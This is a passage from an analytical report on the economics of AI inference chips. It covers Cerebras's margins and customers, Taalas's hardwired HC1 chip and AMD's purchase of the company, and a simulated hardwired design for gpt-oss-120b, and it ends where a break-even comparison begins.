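Both items rose sharply in the quarter of the share sale. When a company gives shares or warrants to a customer, US accounting rules treat their value as a price cut and subtract it from revenue over the life of the contract. Share-based pay for staff who build or run the systems counts as a direct cost. Cerebras publishes a "core" margin that excludes both items, along with the building and power costs that customers reimburse. The next table shows the effect of removing these from the second-quarter margin one at a time.

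| Second quarter of 2026 | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| Under US accounting rules | 14.2% |
| Without the warrants | 31.1% |
| Also without share-based pay and related payroll tax | 38.2% |
| Also without reimbursed costs (Cerebras's "core" margin) | 40.6% |

The core margin had been about 46.5% in the first quarter, so only about six points of the 30-point fall in the official margin came from the underlying business. Cerebras's finance chief, Bob Komin, had warned investors that a deal to lease back computing capacity from others would lower the core margin on cloud services by 10 to 15 points for the rest of the year, according to Quartz (2026). Cerebras's figures imply that this margin fell from 53% to 42%, within the range he had predicted. The overall core margin was higher than the 36% to 38% that Cerebras had forecast.

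The third-quarter recovery in margin is weak evidence about the cost of wafers, because without the warrants the margin would have been about 32%, almost the same as in the second quarter. Securities Times' *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026) reported that the margin on cloud services rose sharply while hardware margins came under pressure. It also reported a core net profit of $29.8 million. But core operations lost about $32 million in the same quarter, so the profit probably came from interest on the cash that Cerebras raised from investors.

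It makes sense to leave out share-based pay when comparing these three quarters, because the listing made the second quarter exceptional. Excluding the warrants is harder to justify, since Cerebras would presumably have had to offer OpenAI a lower price without them. Counting the warrants as a discount and leaving out share-based pay gives a second-quarter margin of 23%. Another $1.1 billion of customer warrants remained to be deducted from revenue in later quarters.

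Even Cerebras's core margin is far below Nvidia's 75%. Komin's long-term target is at least 60%. Cerebras customers therefore pay a smaller markup than Nvidia customers, so if tokens from Cerebras hardware still cost more than ordinary GPU tokens, the hardware must be the reason. The low margin also suggests that Cerebras doesn't yet keep much of any premium users pay for fast answers. OpenAI sets the price of its own tokens and may be keeping more.

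### Data centres and new customers

Cerebras can make systems faster than it can find data-centre space for them. By August it had more than 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027, and by November it had 700. The OpenAI contract alone requires 750 megawatts by 2028. In November chief executive Andrew Feldman said the first capacity for OpenAI was behind schedule because of delays in data-centre contracts (Sina Finance, 2026).

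A CS-3 that sits idle for six months until a building is ready loses an eighth of a four-year life, and it is closer to competing with the CS-5 before it has earned any revenue. Burke warns that missed deliveries could also let OpenAI take control of the loan money and demand repayment.

Cerebras earned 86% of its 2025 revenue from two related organisations in the United Arab Emirates, and it now depends on OpenAI for most of its future sales. Prior (December 5, 2026) wrote in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* that the company's relationship with OpenAI was moving its shares more than any partnership announced that month.

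Cerebras has added other large customers. Amazon's cloud business signed up in March, and Oracle plans to offer Cerebras systems in its cloud in 2027. In November Cerebras announced an agreement with Microsoft, which it expects to produce revenue from the first quarter of 2027, but it gave few other details. These deals look small so far. The backlog grew from $25.4 billion in June to $26.1 billion in September. Allowing for revenue earned in between, new orders totaled about $0.9 billion. Even if revenue triples in 2027, as Cerebras expects, it would equal only about a ninth of the backlog.

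### The fivefold gain from AMD and Amazon chips

Cerebras now plans to leave prefill to other companies' chips. AMD (2026) announced in July that its Helios racks would process prompts while Cerebras's wafers generated the answers, and that the combination would produce up to five times as many tokens per second per watt. Cerebras plans to have the combined system in production in the last quarter of 2026. It expects to offer the same gain through Amazon's Bedrock service in early 2027, with Amazon's Trainium3 chips doing the prefill.

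The gain is plausible because prefill is a poor use of a wafer: an $800,000 CS-3 does only as much 16-bit arithmetic as $500,000 worth of H100s. Suppose prefill takes up a share f of the wafers' energy and a GPU needs only a tenth as much energy for the same prompts. Moving prefill to GPUs then multiplies the tokens per watt by

> gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + 0.1 × f)

A fivefold gain requires an f of 0.89. Coding agents send such long prompts that prefill could easily take that share of a wafer's time, unless the system has kept most of the KV cache from earlier requests. With short prompts, where prefill takes half of the energy, the gain is only 1.8 times.

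AMD and Cerebras calculated the fivefold gain by simulating the combined system running Kimi 2.6, which has a trillion weights. They compared the combined system with Cerebras wafers alone and expressed the gain per watt, which leaves out the price of the Helios racks. The result makes it more likely that Cerebras can bring its costs down towards those in the decode-only table. It doesn't show that the combined system would produce tokens more cheaply than Helios racks alone, and AMD doesn't market it as cheaper. AMD recommends the combined system for customers who need the fastest possible answers, and Helios alone for serving as many tokens as possible.

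## Taalas: a language model built into the wiring of a chip

Cerebras keeps a model's weights in SRAM, which takes up so much silicon that a large model needs dozens of wafers. Taalas, a start-up founded in Toronto in 2023, builds the weights into the chip's circuit, where they take up far less room but can't be changed afterwards. Its first chip, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from July 2024 with the same dimensions as the Llama 3 8B in the earlier examples. An HC1 therefore loses its value when customers stop wanting that model, even if the chip still works.

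### How the HC1 stores a weight

SRAM uses six transistors per bit, so a 4-bit weight takes 24, and the chip needs more to multiply by it. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), Taalas's co-founder and chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, says that a single transistor in the HC1 both stores a 4-bit weight and does the multiplication. The weights are in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory sets through the pattern of the metal wiring.

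Taalas keeps the details of this circuit secret. A 4-bit weight can have only 16 values, so one plausible design would calculate all 16 possible products once for each number that enters a layer of the model, and put them on 16 wires. The wiring of each weight's transistor would then select the right product, and the chip would only have to add up the results.

The chip keeps each user's KV cache in SRAM beside the weights, so it fetches nothing from external memory. At 17,000 tokens a second, a token takes 59 microseconds to pass through all 32 layers. An H100 takes 4.8 milliseconds, about 80 times as long, just to read the weights once.

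The HC1 is 815 square millimetres, close to the size limit for an ordinary chip. TSMC makes it with an older 6-nanometre process. It needs no HBM or liquid cooling. Ten HC1 cards fit in a server that draws 2.5 kilowatts.

Taalas changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers to put a different model on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Both are metal layers, which a factory adds after making the transistors, so the factory could prepare unfinished wafers in advance and add the wiring when a model arrives. Taalas says it can go from a new model's weights to working cards in two months.

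Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, suspects from the model's age that the real lead time is long. Llama 3.1 was 19 months old when Taalas launched the HC1 in February 2026. But Taalas also had to design the rest of the chip during that time, so its second model will be a better test of the two-month claim.

### What owners can still adjust

Owners can fine-tune the HC1 with low-rank adapters, or LoRAs, which are small sets of extra weights that the chip keeps in SRAM. If W is a grid of hardwired weights and x is the list of numbers entering it, the adapter adds two thin grids, A and B:

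> output = W × x + B × (A × x)

Many of the grids in Llama 3.1 8B are 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million weights each. If A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, the adapter adds 131,072 weights to such a grid, or 0.8%. This is enough to teach the model a style or a narrow task, but not to make an old, small model as capable as a new, large one.

Owners can also set the context length, which is how much text the model can consider at once, but the chip's SRAM capacity keeps it short. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors, and the weights need at least eight billion of them. Even if all the rest were used for SRAM cells, they would hold only 0.94 gigabytes. At 16-bit precision, that is enough KV cache for about 7,100 tokens, shared among all the chip's users. On a GPU, Llama 3.1 8B can handle 128,000 tokens in a single conversation. Storing the cache in 4-bit numbers would raise the HC1's limit to about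 28,600 tokens, still too few for most coding agents.

The HC1 also gives worse answers than a GPU running the same model. Taalas began its design before the industry had settled on standard low-precision formats, so it used its own mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights. A 3-bit weight can have only eight different values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit one. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic acknowledges "some quality degradations". *Taalas HC1*, an article in The Kaitchup, a newsletter whose author has worked for Taalas as a contractor, says the compression clearly affects quality. Neither gives test scores, so it is hard to say how much accuracy a buyer would lose.

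### What Taalas claims and who has checked it

Bajic claims that the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens a second per user, costs a twentieth as much to build as the alternatives and uses a tenth of the power. Taalas measured the speeds of the HC1 and Nvidia's B200 itself, and took the other speeds in its comparison from Nvidia and Artificial Analysis. ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* implies about 600 tokens a second for the B200. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* lists most of the other speeds and reports the result of heise online's own trial of the HC1 through Taalas's public chatbot.

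| Hardware running Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens a second for one user | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| HC1 | About 17,000 | Taalas |
| HC1, public chatbot | Almost 16,000 | heise online |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis |
| Nvidia B200 | About 600 | Taalas |
| Nvidia H200 | About 230 | Nvidia |

The speed is therefore real, at least for short chats, but the claims about cost and power have less support. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (August 2026) still described the HC1's speed and power consumption as company figures awaiting independent validation.

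Taalas's claim to use a tenth of the power also depends on what it is comparing. Including each one's share of the server, an HC1 card draws 250 watts, an H100 about 1,300 and a B200 about 1,800. The GPUs draw only five to seven times as much as the card, so Taalas must be comparing something other than one card with one GPU, perhaps systems with the same output.

### One fast user or hundreds of slow ones

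The speed comparison is based on GPUs serving a single user, which is their worst case. A comparison of cost per token has to be based on a GPU serving as many users as it can at an acceptable speed.

Taalas's test used prompts of 1,000 tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens. Suppose an H100 does the same work with 8-bit numbers and has to give each user 42 tokens a second, which is faster than people read. Each step can then last at most 23.8 milliseconds. Reading the weights takes 2.4 milliseconds of that. Each user adds 0.029 milliseconds for reading the KV cache, which averages 1,500 tokens, and another 0.008 for prefill, since the GPU has to process one prompt token for every answer token. The number of users that fit is

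> users = (23.8 − 2.4) ÷ (0.029 + 0.008) ≈ 570

Together, these users receive about 24,000 tokens a second, more than the HC1 produces for its one user. A GB200, with 2.4 times the memory bandwidth and 2.5 times the arithmetic throughput, could serve about 1,470 users and produce 62,000 tokens a second.

Real software won't reach these limits. If it gets halfway, an H100 produces 12,000 tokens a second and a GB200 produces 31,000. Half seems a reasonable guess, because Nvidia has reported about 12,000 tokens a second from an H200 running Llama 2 13B, an older and larger model. At that rate, an HC1 has roughly the total throughput of one and a half H100s or half a GB200, although it is more than 70 times as fast as an H200 for a single user.

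The HC1's total throughput could exceed 17,000 tokens per second if different layers can process different users' tokens at the same time, but Taalas publishes only the speed per user. The small SRAM would limit the gain, since its 0.94 gigabytes could hold at most three of these conversations with a 16-bit cache, or perhaps a dozen with a heavily compressed one.

### A chip that lasts one year against a GPU that lasts five

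Taalas hasn't announced a price for the HC1. At a twentieth of the price of the $40,000 GPU in the earlier examples, it would cost $2,000. If the HC1 is useful for one year and the GPU for five, straight-line depreciation is $2,000 a year for the HC1, a quarter of the GPU's $8,000. With a 10% cost of capital, the yearly charges are $2,200 and $10,550, so the HC1 costs only about a fifth as much because its shorter life saves interest.

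The next table adds throughput and running costs. It assumes that all three chips do paid work 70% of the time and that running costs are proportional to power, with an H100 costing $0.40 an hour to run. The GPUs run at half their theoretical throughput.

| | HC1 | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price with share of server | $2,000 | $40,000 | $54,000 |
| Life | 1 year | 5 years | 5 years |
| Cost per paid hour | $0.44 | $2.12 | $2.88 |
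| Tokens a second in total | 17,000 | 12,000 | 31,000 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.007 | $0.049 | $0.026 |
| Tokens a second per watt | 68 | 9 | 17 |

On these assumptions, the HC1's tokens cost about a seventh as much as the H100's and a little over a quarter as much as the GB200's. Perfect software would halve the GPUs' cost per token, but the HC1 would still be somewhat cheaper than the GB200. The HC1 also produces four times as many tokens per watt as the GB200, despite its older manufacturing process.

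The Kaitchup puts the HC1's cost at $0.0075 per million tokens, almost the same as in the table, but doesn't explain how it got this figure. It also calls the HC1 13 times cheaper than Cerebras, which charged $0.10 per million tokens for the same model in February. This comparison is probably between Taalas's cost and Cerebras's price, which would overstate the gap.

The HC1's price is the weakest assumption in the table. Taalas's claim refers to the cost of building the chip, while the GPU prices include Nvidia's large profit margin. If the HC1 sold at a similar margin, a card could cost several times more than $2,000. At about $8,400 per card, the HC1's tokens would cost as much as the GB200's.

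Rapid depreciation matters less for a chip as cheap as the HC1, as long as somebody wants the model. At $2,000 a card, the HC1 would match the GB200's cost per token even if its owner replaced it about every eleven weeks, or if it lasted a year but sat idle for more than 80% of that time.

### The models planned for 2026

Taalas promised two more products for 2026. In February, Bajic expected a mid-sized reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, to reach Taalas's laboratory in the spring. It would use the HC1 platform and join Taalas's online service soon afterwards. A frontier model would follow in the winter on a second-generation platform, the HC2, which uses standard 4-bit numbers and should therefore lose less quality. The Next Platform reported that an HC2 chip would hold 20 billion weights, up from eight billion on the HC1, and that a frontier model would be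 split across several cards.

Neither product seems to have reached customers by August. SiliconANGLE still described the HC2 by the model size it "targets", and Futurum's analysis of the company covers only the HC1. The reasoning model therefore appears to be late, but the winter deadline for the frontier model hasn't passed.

Taalas has published estimates that a group of its chips running DeepSeek-R1 would produce 12,000 tokens a second per user at 7.6 cents per million tokens, according to The Kaitchup. The estimates come from a simulation, and hardwiring such a large model raises problems that an 8-billion-weight chip avoids.

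### Why AMD bought Taalas

AMD (2026) announced on August 6 that it had agreed to buy Taalas. AMD plans to build Taalas's technology into its future AI chips and to develop systems that combine it with Instinct GPUs. Vamsi Boppana, who runs AMD's AI group, said customers should be able to choose the right hardware for every AI workload.

AMD didn't disclose the price at the time. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026), citing AMD's quarterly report, says the deal closed on November 17 and was worth about $2.9 billion in cash and shares. Up to $1.4 billion of that depends on conditions, so AMD committed to only about half of the total. Webrazzi's *AMD, yapay zeka çipi girişimi Taalas'ı yaklaşık 2,9 milyar dolara satın aldı* (2026) gives the same total. That is still a high price for a company that had launched one demonstration chip, with a team of 24 and $30 million of spending.

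Futurum thinks AMD mainly wanted the automated design process and the engineers, several of whom had worked at AMD, and it doesn't assume the HC1 line will continue in its current form. AMD could use Taalas's methods to hardwire part of a GPU for one large customer and leave the rest programmable. This is speculation, but it fits AMD's announcement, which describes combining the technology with GPUs and includes no promise to sell more chips like the HC1. A partly hardwired GPU would also keep some value after its model went out of use.

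### Who would buy a small model that can't change

A hardwired chip would best suit customers who have a large volume of simple work and little need for a better model next year. Sorting messages or extracting names and dates from documents might qualify. Voice assistants could also benefit from the speed. The HC1 finishes a 1,000-token answer in 0.06 seconds, while a GPU running at 42 tokens a second takes 24 seconds.

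Speed can also make up for some of a small model's weakness. The Kaitchup suggests letting a fast reasoning model think for longer, or having it write several answers and choosing the best. An HC1 could write ten 1,000-token answers one after another in 0.6 seconds. Generating several answers helps most when a program can check which one is right, as with code that has tests.

The Next Platform argues that models are becoming stable enough to hardwire, because the time between major releases is growing and users get attached to the models they know. The first reason looks weak after a year in which the leading labs replaced their best models every few months. The second is stronger, because a company that has tested a model thoroughly for one task may prefer to keep it even when newer models come out.

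Small models are already very cheap to run, so the HC1 can save little money. On the figures in the table, a million answers of 1,000 tokens cost $49 on an H100, $26 on a GB200 and $7 on an HC1. Few customers would accept worse answers and a fixed model to save $19 per million answers over a GB200, though they might accept them for the speed.

Small savings also make it harder to recover the one-time cost of a new version. Paresh Kharya, Taalas's head of products, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting it onto Taalas chips in reasonable volumes. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, that would be $10 million. An HC1 saves about 1.9 cents per million tokens compared with a GB200, so it would take about 535 trillion tokens to save $10 million. About 1,400 cards could produce that many in a year, but there would have to be enough demand for that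 many tokens from one small model.

If demand for the model disappears, the owner can't move the card to other work the way owners of old A100s do. heise online points out that Llama 3.1 8B was already quite old when the HC1 appeared and that a compressed version runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer. A buyer should therefore assume a used HC1 is worth nothing.

Pairing the chip with GPUs, as AMD plans, could extend its useful life. A hardwired small model could draft several tokens ahead for a large model on the GPUs to check, as Nvidia proposes for its Groq chips. The HC1 would take about a quarter of a millisecond to draft four tokens. The large model rejects bad drafts, so an outdated small model would slow the system down without making its answers worse. The owner could keep the chip after replacing the large model, as long as both models split text into tokens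 the same way and the new one accepted enough of the drafts.

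## A design study for hardwiring a large model

The model in Taalas's HC1 has eight billion weights, while chatbots and coding agents usually run on much larger ones. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to hardwire gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. The researchers, most of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, laid out the main circuits of their chip, the HNLPU, for a 5-nanometre process and simulated the complete system, but they haven't manufactured the chip.

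### Why a plain design needs 200 sets of masks

A factory prints each layer of a chip through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer. A 5-nanometre chip needs about 70 masks, and a full set costs about $30 million. The factory can use the same set to print any number of identical chips.

The obvious way to hardwire a model is to give every weight its own small circuit, which multiplies an input by that weight and adds the result to a total. Each circuit takes at least 200 transistors. For 120 billion weights, the circuits would cover about 176,000 square millimetres, or more than 200 fields, where a field is the largest area a factory can print in one exposure. Cerebras can reuse its masks because it prints the same field 84 times on a wafer, but each field of a hardwired model contains different weights and needs its own set of masks. 200 sets would cost $6 billion.

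The HNLPU stores the weights in the routes of its wires instead. Each output of a layer is a sum of up to 2,880 inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. Since 4-bit weights have only 16 possible values, many inputs share the same weight, and the chip can add those inputs together before it multiplies:

> a × x₁ + a × x₂ + a × x₃ = a × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

For each output, the chip has 16 regions, one for each possible value of a weight. A wire takes each input to the region that matches that input's weight. Each region adds up its inputs and multiplies the sum once, so 16 multipliers replace 2,880. Inputs arrive one bit at a time, so most of the adding is just counting ones. The wires run above the transistors and take up almost no extra silicon.

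This makes the circuits about 15 times denser, and the model fits on 16 chips of 827 square millimetres each. Sixteen full sets of masks would still cost $480 million, so Liu and colleagues confine the model's wiring to a few upper metal layers and keep everything below identical on all 16 chips. The chips can share 60 of their 70 masks, including all those for extreme ultraviolet light, which cost five to eight times as much as ordinary ones. Sharing reduces the cost of the masks by another factor of 7.4, to $65 million. The denser circuits and shared masks together produce the 112-fold reduction that the paper reports.

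Wafers, packaging, testing, licences and design tools bring the one-time design cost to $184 million. Changing the weights later requires new masks only for the upper layers and costs $44.3 million.

### Why the GPU baseline is too low

In the simulation, the HNLPU produces 249,960 tokens a second and 36 tokens per joule. Liu and colleagues calculate that its throughput is 5,555 times that of an H100, which implies only 45 tokens a second for the GPU. They say they tuned each system for its highest throughput but don't give the H100's batch size.

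The HNLPU's reported throughput depends on a large batch. The chip splits each of the model's 36 layers into six steps and can work on a different token in each step, so it can have up to 216 tokens in progress at once. During decode, these tokens have to come from 216 different conversations. Each user therefore gets about 1,157 tokens a second, which would also be the chip's total output if it had only one user.

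SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* covers the same model with prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens each, close to the study's 2,000-token length. With about eight requests running at once, each user of the H100s gets 216 tokens a second. A total of 45 tokens a second is therefore too low even for an H100 with a single user. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* also has a result for 8,000-token prompts.

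| Hardware | Tokens a second per user | Tokens a second per GPU or system | Number equal to one HNLPU system |
|---|---|---|---|
| HNLPU, simulated | 1,157 | 249,960 | 1 |
| H100 in the study | Not given | 45 | 5,555 |
| H100, 1,000-token prompts | 117 | About 2,620 | 95 |
| H100, 8,000-token prompts | 50 | 8,973 | 28 |
| GB200, 1,000-token prompts | 117 | About 19,100 | 13 |

The two approximate figures are SemiAnalysis's hourly cost divided by its cost per token. SemiAnalysis's figures include prompt tokens, which doesn't put the HNLPU at a disadvantage because it processes prompt and answer tokens at the same rate.

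The study's comparison with Cerebras has a similar problem. It lists the WSE-3 at 2,940 tokens a second, based partly on tests of Cerebras's public cloud, but that is probably the speed one customer gets while the same hardware serves others. If so, Cerebras is more than twice as fast as the HNLPU for each user. OpenAI's Jalapeño, which can load any model, also ran GPT-OSS at about 1,400 tokens a second per user, according to SemiAnalysis.

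The HNLPU keeps more of its advantage in energy efficiency. At its measured throughput for short prompts, an H100 produces about two tokens per joule, so the HNLPU is about 18 times as efficient. It is three to four times as efficient as a GB200. But electricity is a small part of the cost of a token, so the higher efficiency lowers that cost by a much smaller factor.

### The 8.57-fold cost advantage

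The study's cost comparison sets eight HNLPU systems against 10,000 H100s over three years. The eight systems produce two million tokens a second and cost $274.8 million, including two updates to the weights. The H100s cost $530.4 million and, at 45 tokens a second each, produce 450,000. The HNLPU's advantage in tokens per dollar is then

> (2,000,000 ÷ $274.8 million) ÷ (450,000 ÷ $530.4 million) ≈ 8.57

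At 2,620 tokens a second each, the same H100s would produce 26 million tokens a second. This would reverse the result, with the H100s producing 6.8 times as many tokens per dollar as the HNLPU, or 4.6 times as many even if the weights never change.

In January 2026 Liu and colleagues revised the design cost to between $59 million and $124 million and raised the claimed cost advantage to between 41.7 and 80.4 times, again with yearly updates. The revision keeps the 5,555-fold speed ratio. If its cost comparison also assumes 45 tokens a second, correcting that figure reduces the advantage to between 0.7 and 1.4 times, which makes the hardwired chip's cost roughly equal to the H100's. A GB200 produces this model's tokens for less than a quarter of the H100's cost, so it would be cheaper than the hardwired chip.

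### How many copies would pay for the design

One HNLPU system running all year produces about 7.9 trillion tokens. If only one copy is built and the model is used for one year, the original $184 million design cost adds $23 per million tokens. With a hundred copies running all year, it adds 23 cents. The table shows the design cost per million tokens for other cases, leaving out interest.

| Busy copies | Tokens a year | Used for 1 year | Used for 3 years | Used for 3 years, new weights each year |
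|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 trillion | $23.34 | $7.78 | $11.53 |
| 8 | 63 trillion | $2.92 | $0.97 | $1.44 |
| 100 | 788 trillion | $0.23 | $0.078 | $0.115 |
| 1,000 | 7,883 trillion | $0.023 | $0.008 | $0.012 |

The owner also has to pay for the chips. Each one is about the size of an H100 and has its own HBM. If each costs $7,500, which is what Nvidia would spend to make the $40,000 GPU in the earlier examples, the 16 chips in a system cost $120,000. The study's budget for servers and networking adds $250,000 per system. If the owner replaces the chips every year and the servers every three years, and pays the same hosting price per kilowatt as for an H100, a system costs about $222,000 a year to build and run, or 2.8 cents per million tokens.

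According to SemiAnalysis, an H100 produces a million tokens for 12.4 cents at 117 tokens a second per user. An HNLPU with yearly updates would match that cost with about 120 busy copies. A GB200 produces a million tokens for 2.7 cents at the same speed, so the HNLPU couldn't undercut it with any number of copies. The GB200's figure may be somewhat low, because SemiAnalysis doesn't count all the chips in some configurations. At 216 tokens a second per user, the GB200's cost rises to 6.1 cents, and the HNLPU would match it with about 350 copies. The HNLPU could be worthwhile with fewer copies if customers would pay extra for its higher speed.

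One model has to process about 950 trillion tokens a year to keep 120 copies busy, or 2,600 tokens a day for each of a billion people. The most popular chatbots might have that much traffic, but they divide it among several models. Many companies share the demand for an open model such as gpt-oss-120b, and each would need its own copies or a common supplier.

A smaller model needs less demand to cover its design cost. Liu and colleagues estimate that hardwiring would cost $38 million for Llama 3 8B, $353 million for DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion weights) and $462 million for Kimi K2 (a trillion weights). The Llama estimate looks realistic, since Taalas had spent $30 million by the time it launched the HC1.

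### How long a model stays in service

The study assumes that a leading model stays in service for three years and gives GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025, after 25 months, although developers could still use it. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026, after 22 months. These are only two models, but both suggest that three years is optimistic for a company's main product.

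Open models have no fixed retirement date, because anyone with the weights can keep running them. Nineteen months after the release of Llama 3.1 8B, Cerebras was still selling access to it. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and SemiAnalysis was still testing it in May 2026.

A model can also lose most of its customers long before it is retired. Suppose there is enough work for 100 HNLPU systems in the first year, 50 in the second and 25 in the third. The design cost is then 13.3 cents per million tokens, compared with 7.8 cents if all 100 stay in use. The owner has also paid for the chips that sit idle.

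The HNLPU's yearly updates are meant to solve this problem, but they can change only the weights. The new model must have the same number of layers and experts, and grids of the same size. Liu and colleagues leave changes to these dimensions for future work. A company that trains its own models could keep them fixed for three years, but it would give up improvements that need a different structure. If every new model needs a new design, the owner has to recover the full design cost within about a year.

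In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) think hardwired models could work if new hardware came out about once a year, to match the release of new models. They acknowledge that this could create a lot of discarded hardware.

Another option, proposed in *Exstill* (2026), is to fix the model's structure in the chip but leave the weights changeable, so that the chip can load a new model if it has the right structure. Such a chip stores weights less densely than a hardwired one, but its owner doesn't need new silicon for every update. *Exstill* also estimates that the HC1's compressed model is only about as good as an ordinary one with 1.7 billion weights, so fixing the weights may save less than the model's size suggests.

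### What hardwiring can't do for the KV cache

Wright and colleagues object that hardwiring removes only part of the cost of inference. The chip no longer has to fetch weights, but it still has to store and read each conversation's KV cache.

This matters most in a data centre, because large batches share each read of the weights among many conversations but, as Benini, Wong and Mitra (2026) point out, do not share the reads of the caches. Singh (2026) calculates in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that one conversation of 128,000 tokens adds 42 gigabytes of cache to the 140 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3 70B. With four such conversations, a GPU reads more cache than weights.

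The HNLPU has 320 megabytes of SRAM per chip for the cache, or 5.1 gigabytes in total, and stores any overflow in HBM. In gpt-oss-120b, half of the layers use only the last 128 tokens. The other half together store about 37 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 3.7 gigabytes. The SRAM can hold only one conversation of that length, but the HNLPU needs 216 conversations at once to reach full throughput.

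The study tested the HNLPU at a length of only 2,000 tokens. If the HBM on each chip is as fast as an H100's, the 16 chips together read 53,600 gigabytes a second. That is enough for the full 249,960 tokens a second at 2,000 tokens, but longer conversations lower the limit:

| Length of each conversation | Cache read for each new token | Most tokens a second the HBM allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 0.08 GB | 680,000 |
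| 8,000 tokens | 0.30 GB | 179,000 |
| 100,000 tokens | 3.7 GB | 14,500 |

At 100,000 tokens, the HNLPU would run at about 6% of its advertised throughput. Sixteen H100s would have nearly the same throughput limit, because they read their caches at the same speed and, with a large batch, the weights are a small part of the data they read. They would cost $640,000, with no design cost. For coding agents with long histories, the HNLPU would therefore lose most of its throughput and cost advantages.

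Better cache compression and faster HBM would help, but they would help GPUs too. Wright and colleagues propose a more radical solution, in which the physical behaviour of a material performs all of the model's calculations. One example is a glass rod a metre long and a millimetre wide, with a trillion weights stored in tiny variations in the glass. Light passing through the rod would perform the whole network's calculations, so there might be no separate cache to move. They estimate that each pass through the model would use about 100 microjoules, compared with about one joule for today's electronics. But they describe their estimates for the surrounding electronics as rough guesses, and nobody yet knows how to train or manufacture such a device at that size.

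Designers of more conventional chips keep the KV cache in ordinary memory. *Ankhdjet* (2026), an open-source tool for designing chips with weights in read-only memory, describes the cache as the one block that can't be hardwired, however large the chip. *BitROM* (2025), another design with fixed weights, warns that the growing cache strains memory bandwidth and wastes energy.

Some of these designs are for phones and other small devices, where hardwiring has a clearer advantage. A phone serves one user, so it can't share each read of the weights among many conversations, and its battery makes the energy savings more valuable. *TOM* (2026) restricts each weight to three values and arranges the circuit so that zero bits take up no area. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes replaceable cartridges, like those for old game consoles, each holding one model. They would use older manufacturing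 processes that cost $3,000 to $5,000 per wafer, compared with more than $15,000 for the newest.

*From LLM to Silicon* (2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate that a 3-nanometre chip with Llama 3.1 8B in read-only memory could produce 29,809 tokens a second for one user while drawing 51 watts. That is nearly twice the HC1's speed at a fifth of its power, but 51 watts is far too much for a phone. A slower chip would use less power, but its maker would have to sell enough devices containing the same language model to pay for the masks.

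## When a specialised chip beats a GPU, and what that does to returns

Chip makers publish token costs for different AI models at different speeds, so readers can rarely compare their figures directly. The table instead shows the price of the hardware divided by its throughput. For example, a $40,000 H100 that produces 2,620 tokens per second costs about $15 for each token per second.

M means measured on real hardware, C means claimed by the chip's maker, S means simulated and E means estimated. In the cost column, the letter applies only to the throughput, because all the hardware prices are estimates.

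| Chip | Model | Cost per token a second | Speed per user, tokens a second | Likely economic life | What would end it | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | gpt-oss-120b | $15 (M) | 117 (M) | 6 years (E) | Models too large for it | Any model that fits, training |
| GB200 | gpt-oss-120b | $2.80 (M) | 117 (M) | 6 years (E) | Newer chips | Any model, training |
| Google Ironwood | Qwen3.5 | $17 (M) | 100 (M) | 6 to 8 years (C) | Newer chips | Any model, training |
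| OpenAI Jalapeño | DeepSeek-R1 | No public price | Over 700, one user (C) | Unknown | OpenAI's next chip | Any language model |
| Groq 3 LPX rack | Gemma 4 31B | $460 (C) | 3,431, one user (M) | Unknown | Larger models | Any language model that fits |
| Cerebras CS-3 | Llama 3 8B | $15 (E) | About 2,000 (M) | 3 to 5 years (E) | Larger models, faster chips | Any language model that fits |
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.12 (M) | 17,000 (M) | 1 year (E) | A change of model | None |
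| HNLPU design | gpt-oss-120b | $1.50, plus $184 million for the design (S) | 1,157 (S) | 1 to 3 years (E) | A change of model | None without new masks |

Costs are comparable only between chips running the same model at similar speeds. On Qwen3.5 at 100 tokens a second per user, a B200 costs about $23 per token a second, a third more than Ironwood. (The prices behind those two figures, about $51,000 and $31,000, come from the chips' hourly costs, assuming a six-year life and a 10% return.)

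### The break-even rule

A specialised chip beats a GPU on cost if it comes out lower on this sum:

> cost per token = (unit cost + design cost ÷ copies − reuse value) ÷ (years of service × tokens a year) + running cost per token

Years of service are the years the chip spends on this one job. Reuse value is what the chip is still worth afterwards, for training or for newer models. The rule leaves out interest, which would count slightly against the chip that lasts longer.

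Suppose customers want Llama 3.1 8B for one more year. An HC1 costs $2,000, putting the model on the chip costs $10 million, and Taalas makes 10,000 cards. At 70% utilisation, a card produces 375 billion tokens in the year, at 0.93 cents per million. A $54,000 GB200 produces 684 billion tokens. Its tokens would cost 8.4 cents per million if it were worthless after that year, but 2.1 cents if it could do other work for four more years and were still worth $43,200.

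The next table changes one input at a time until the two chips' tokens cost the same.

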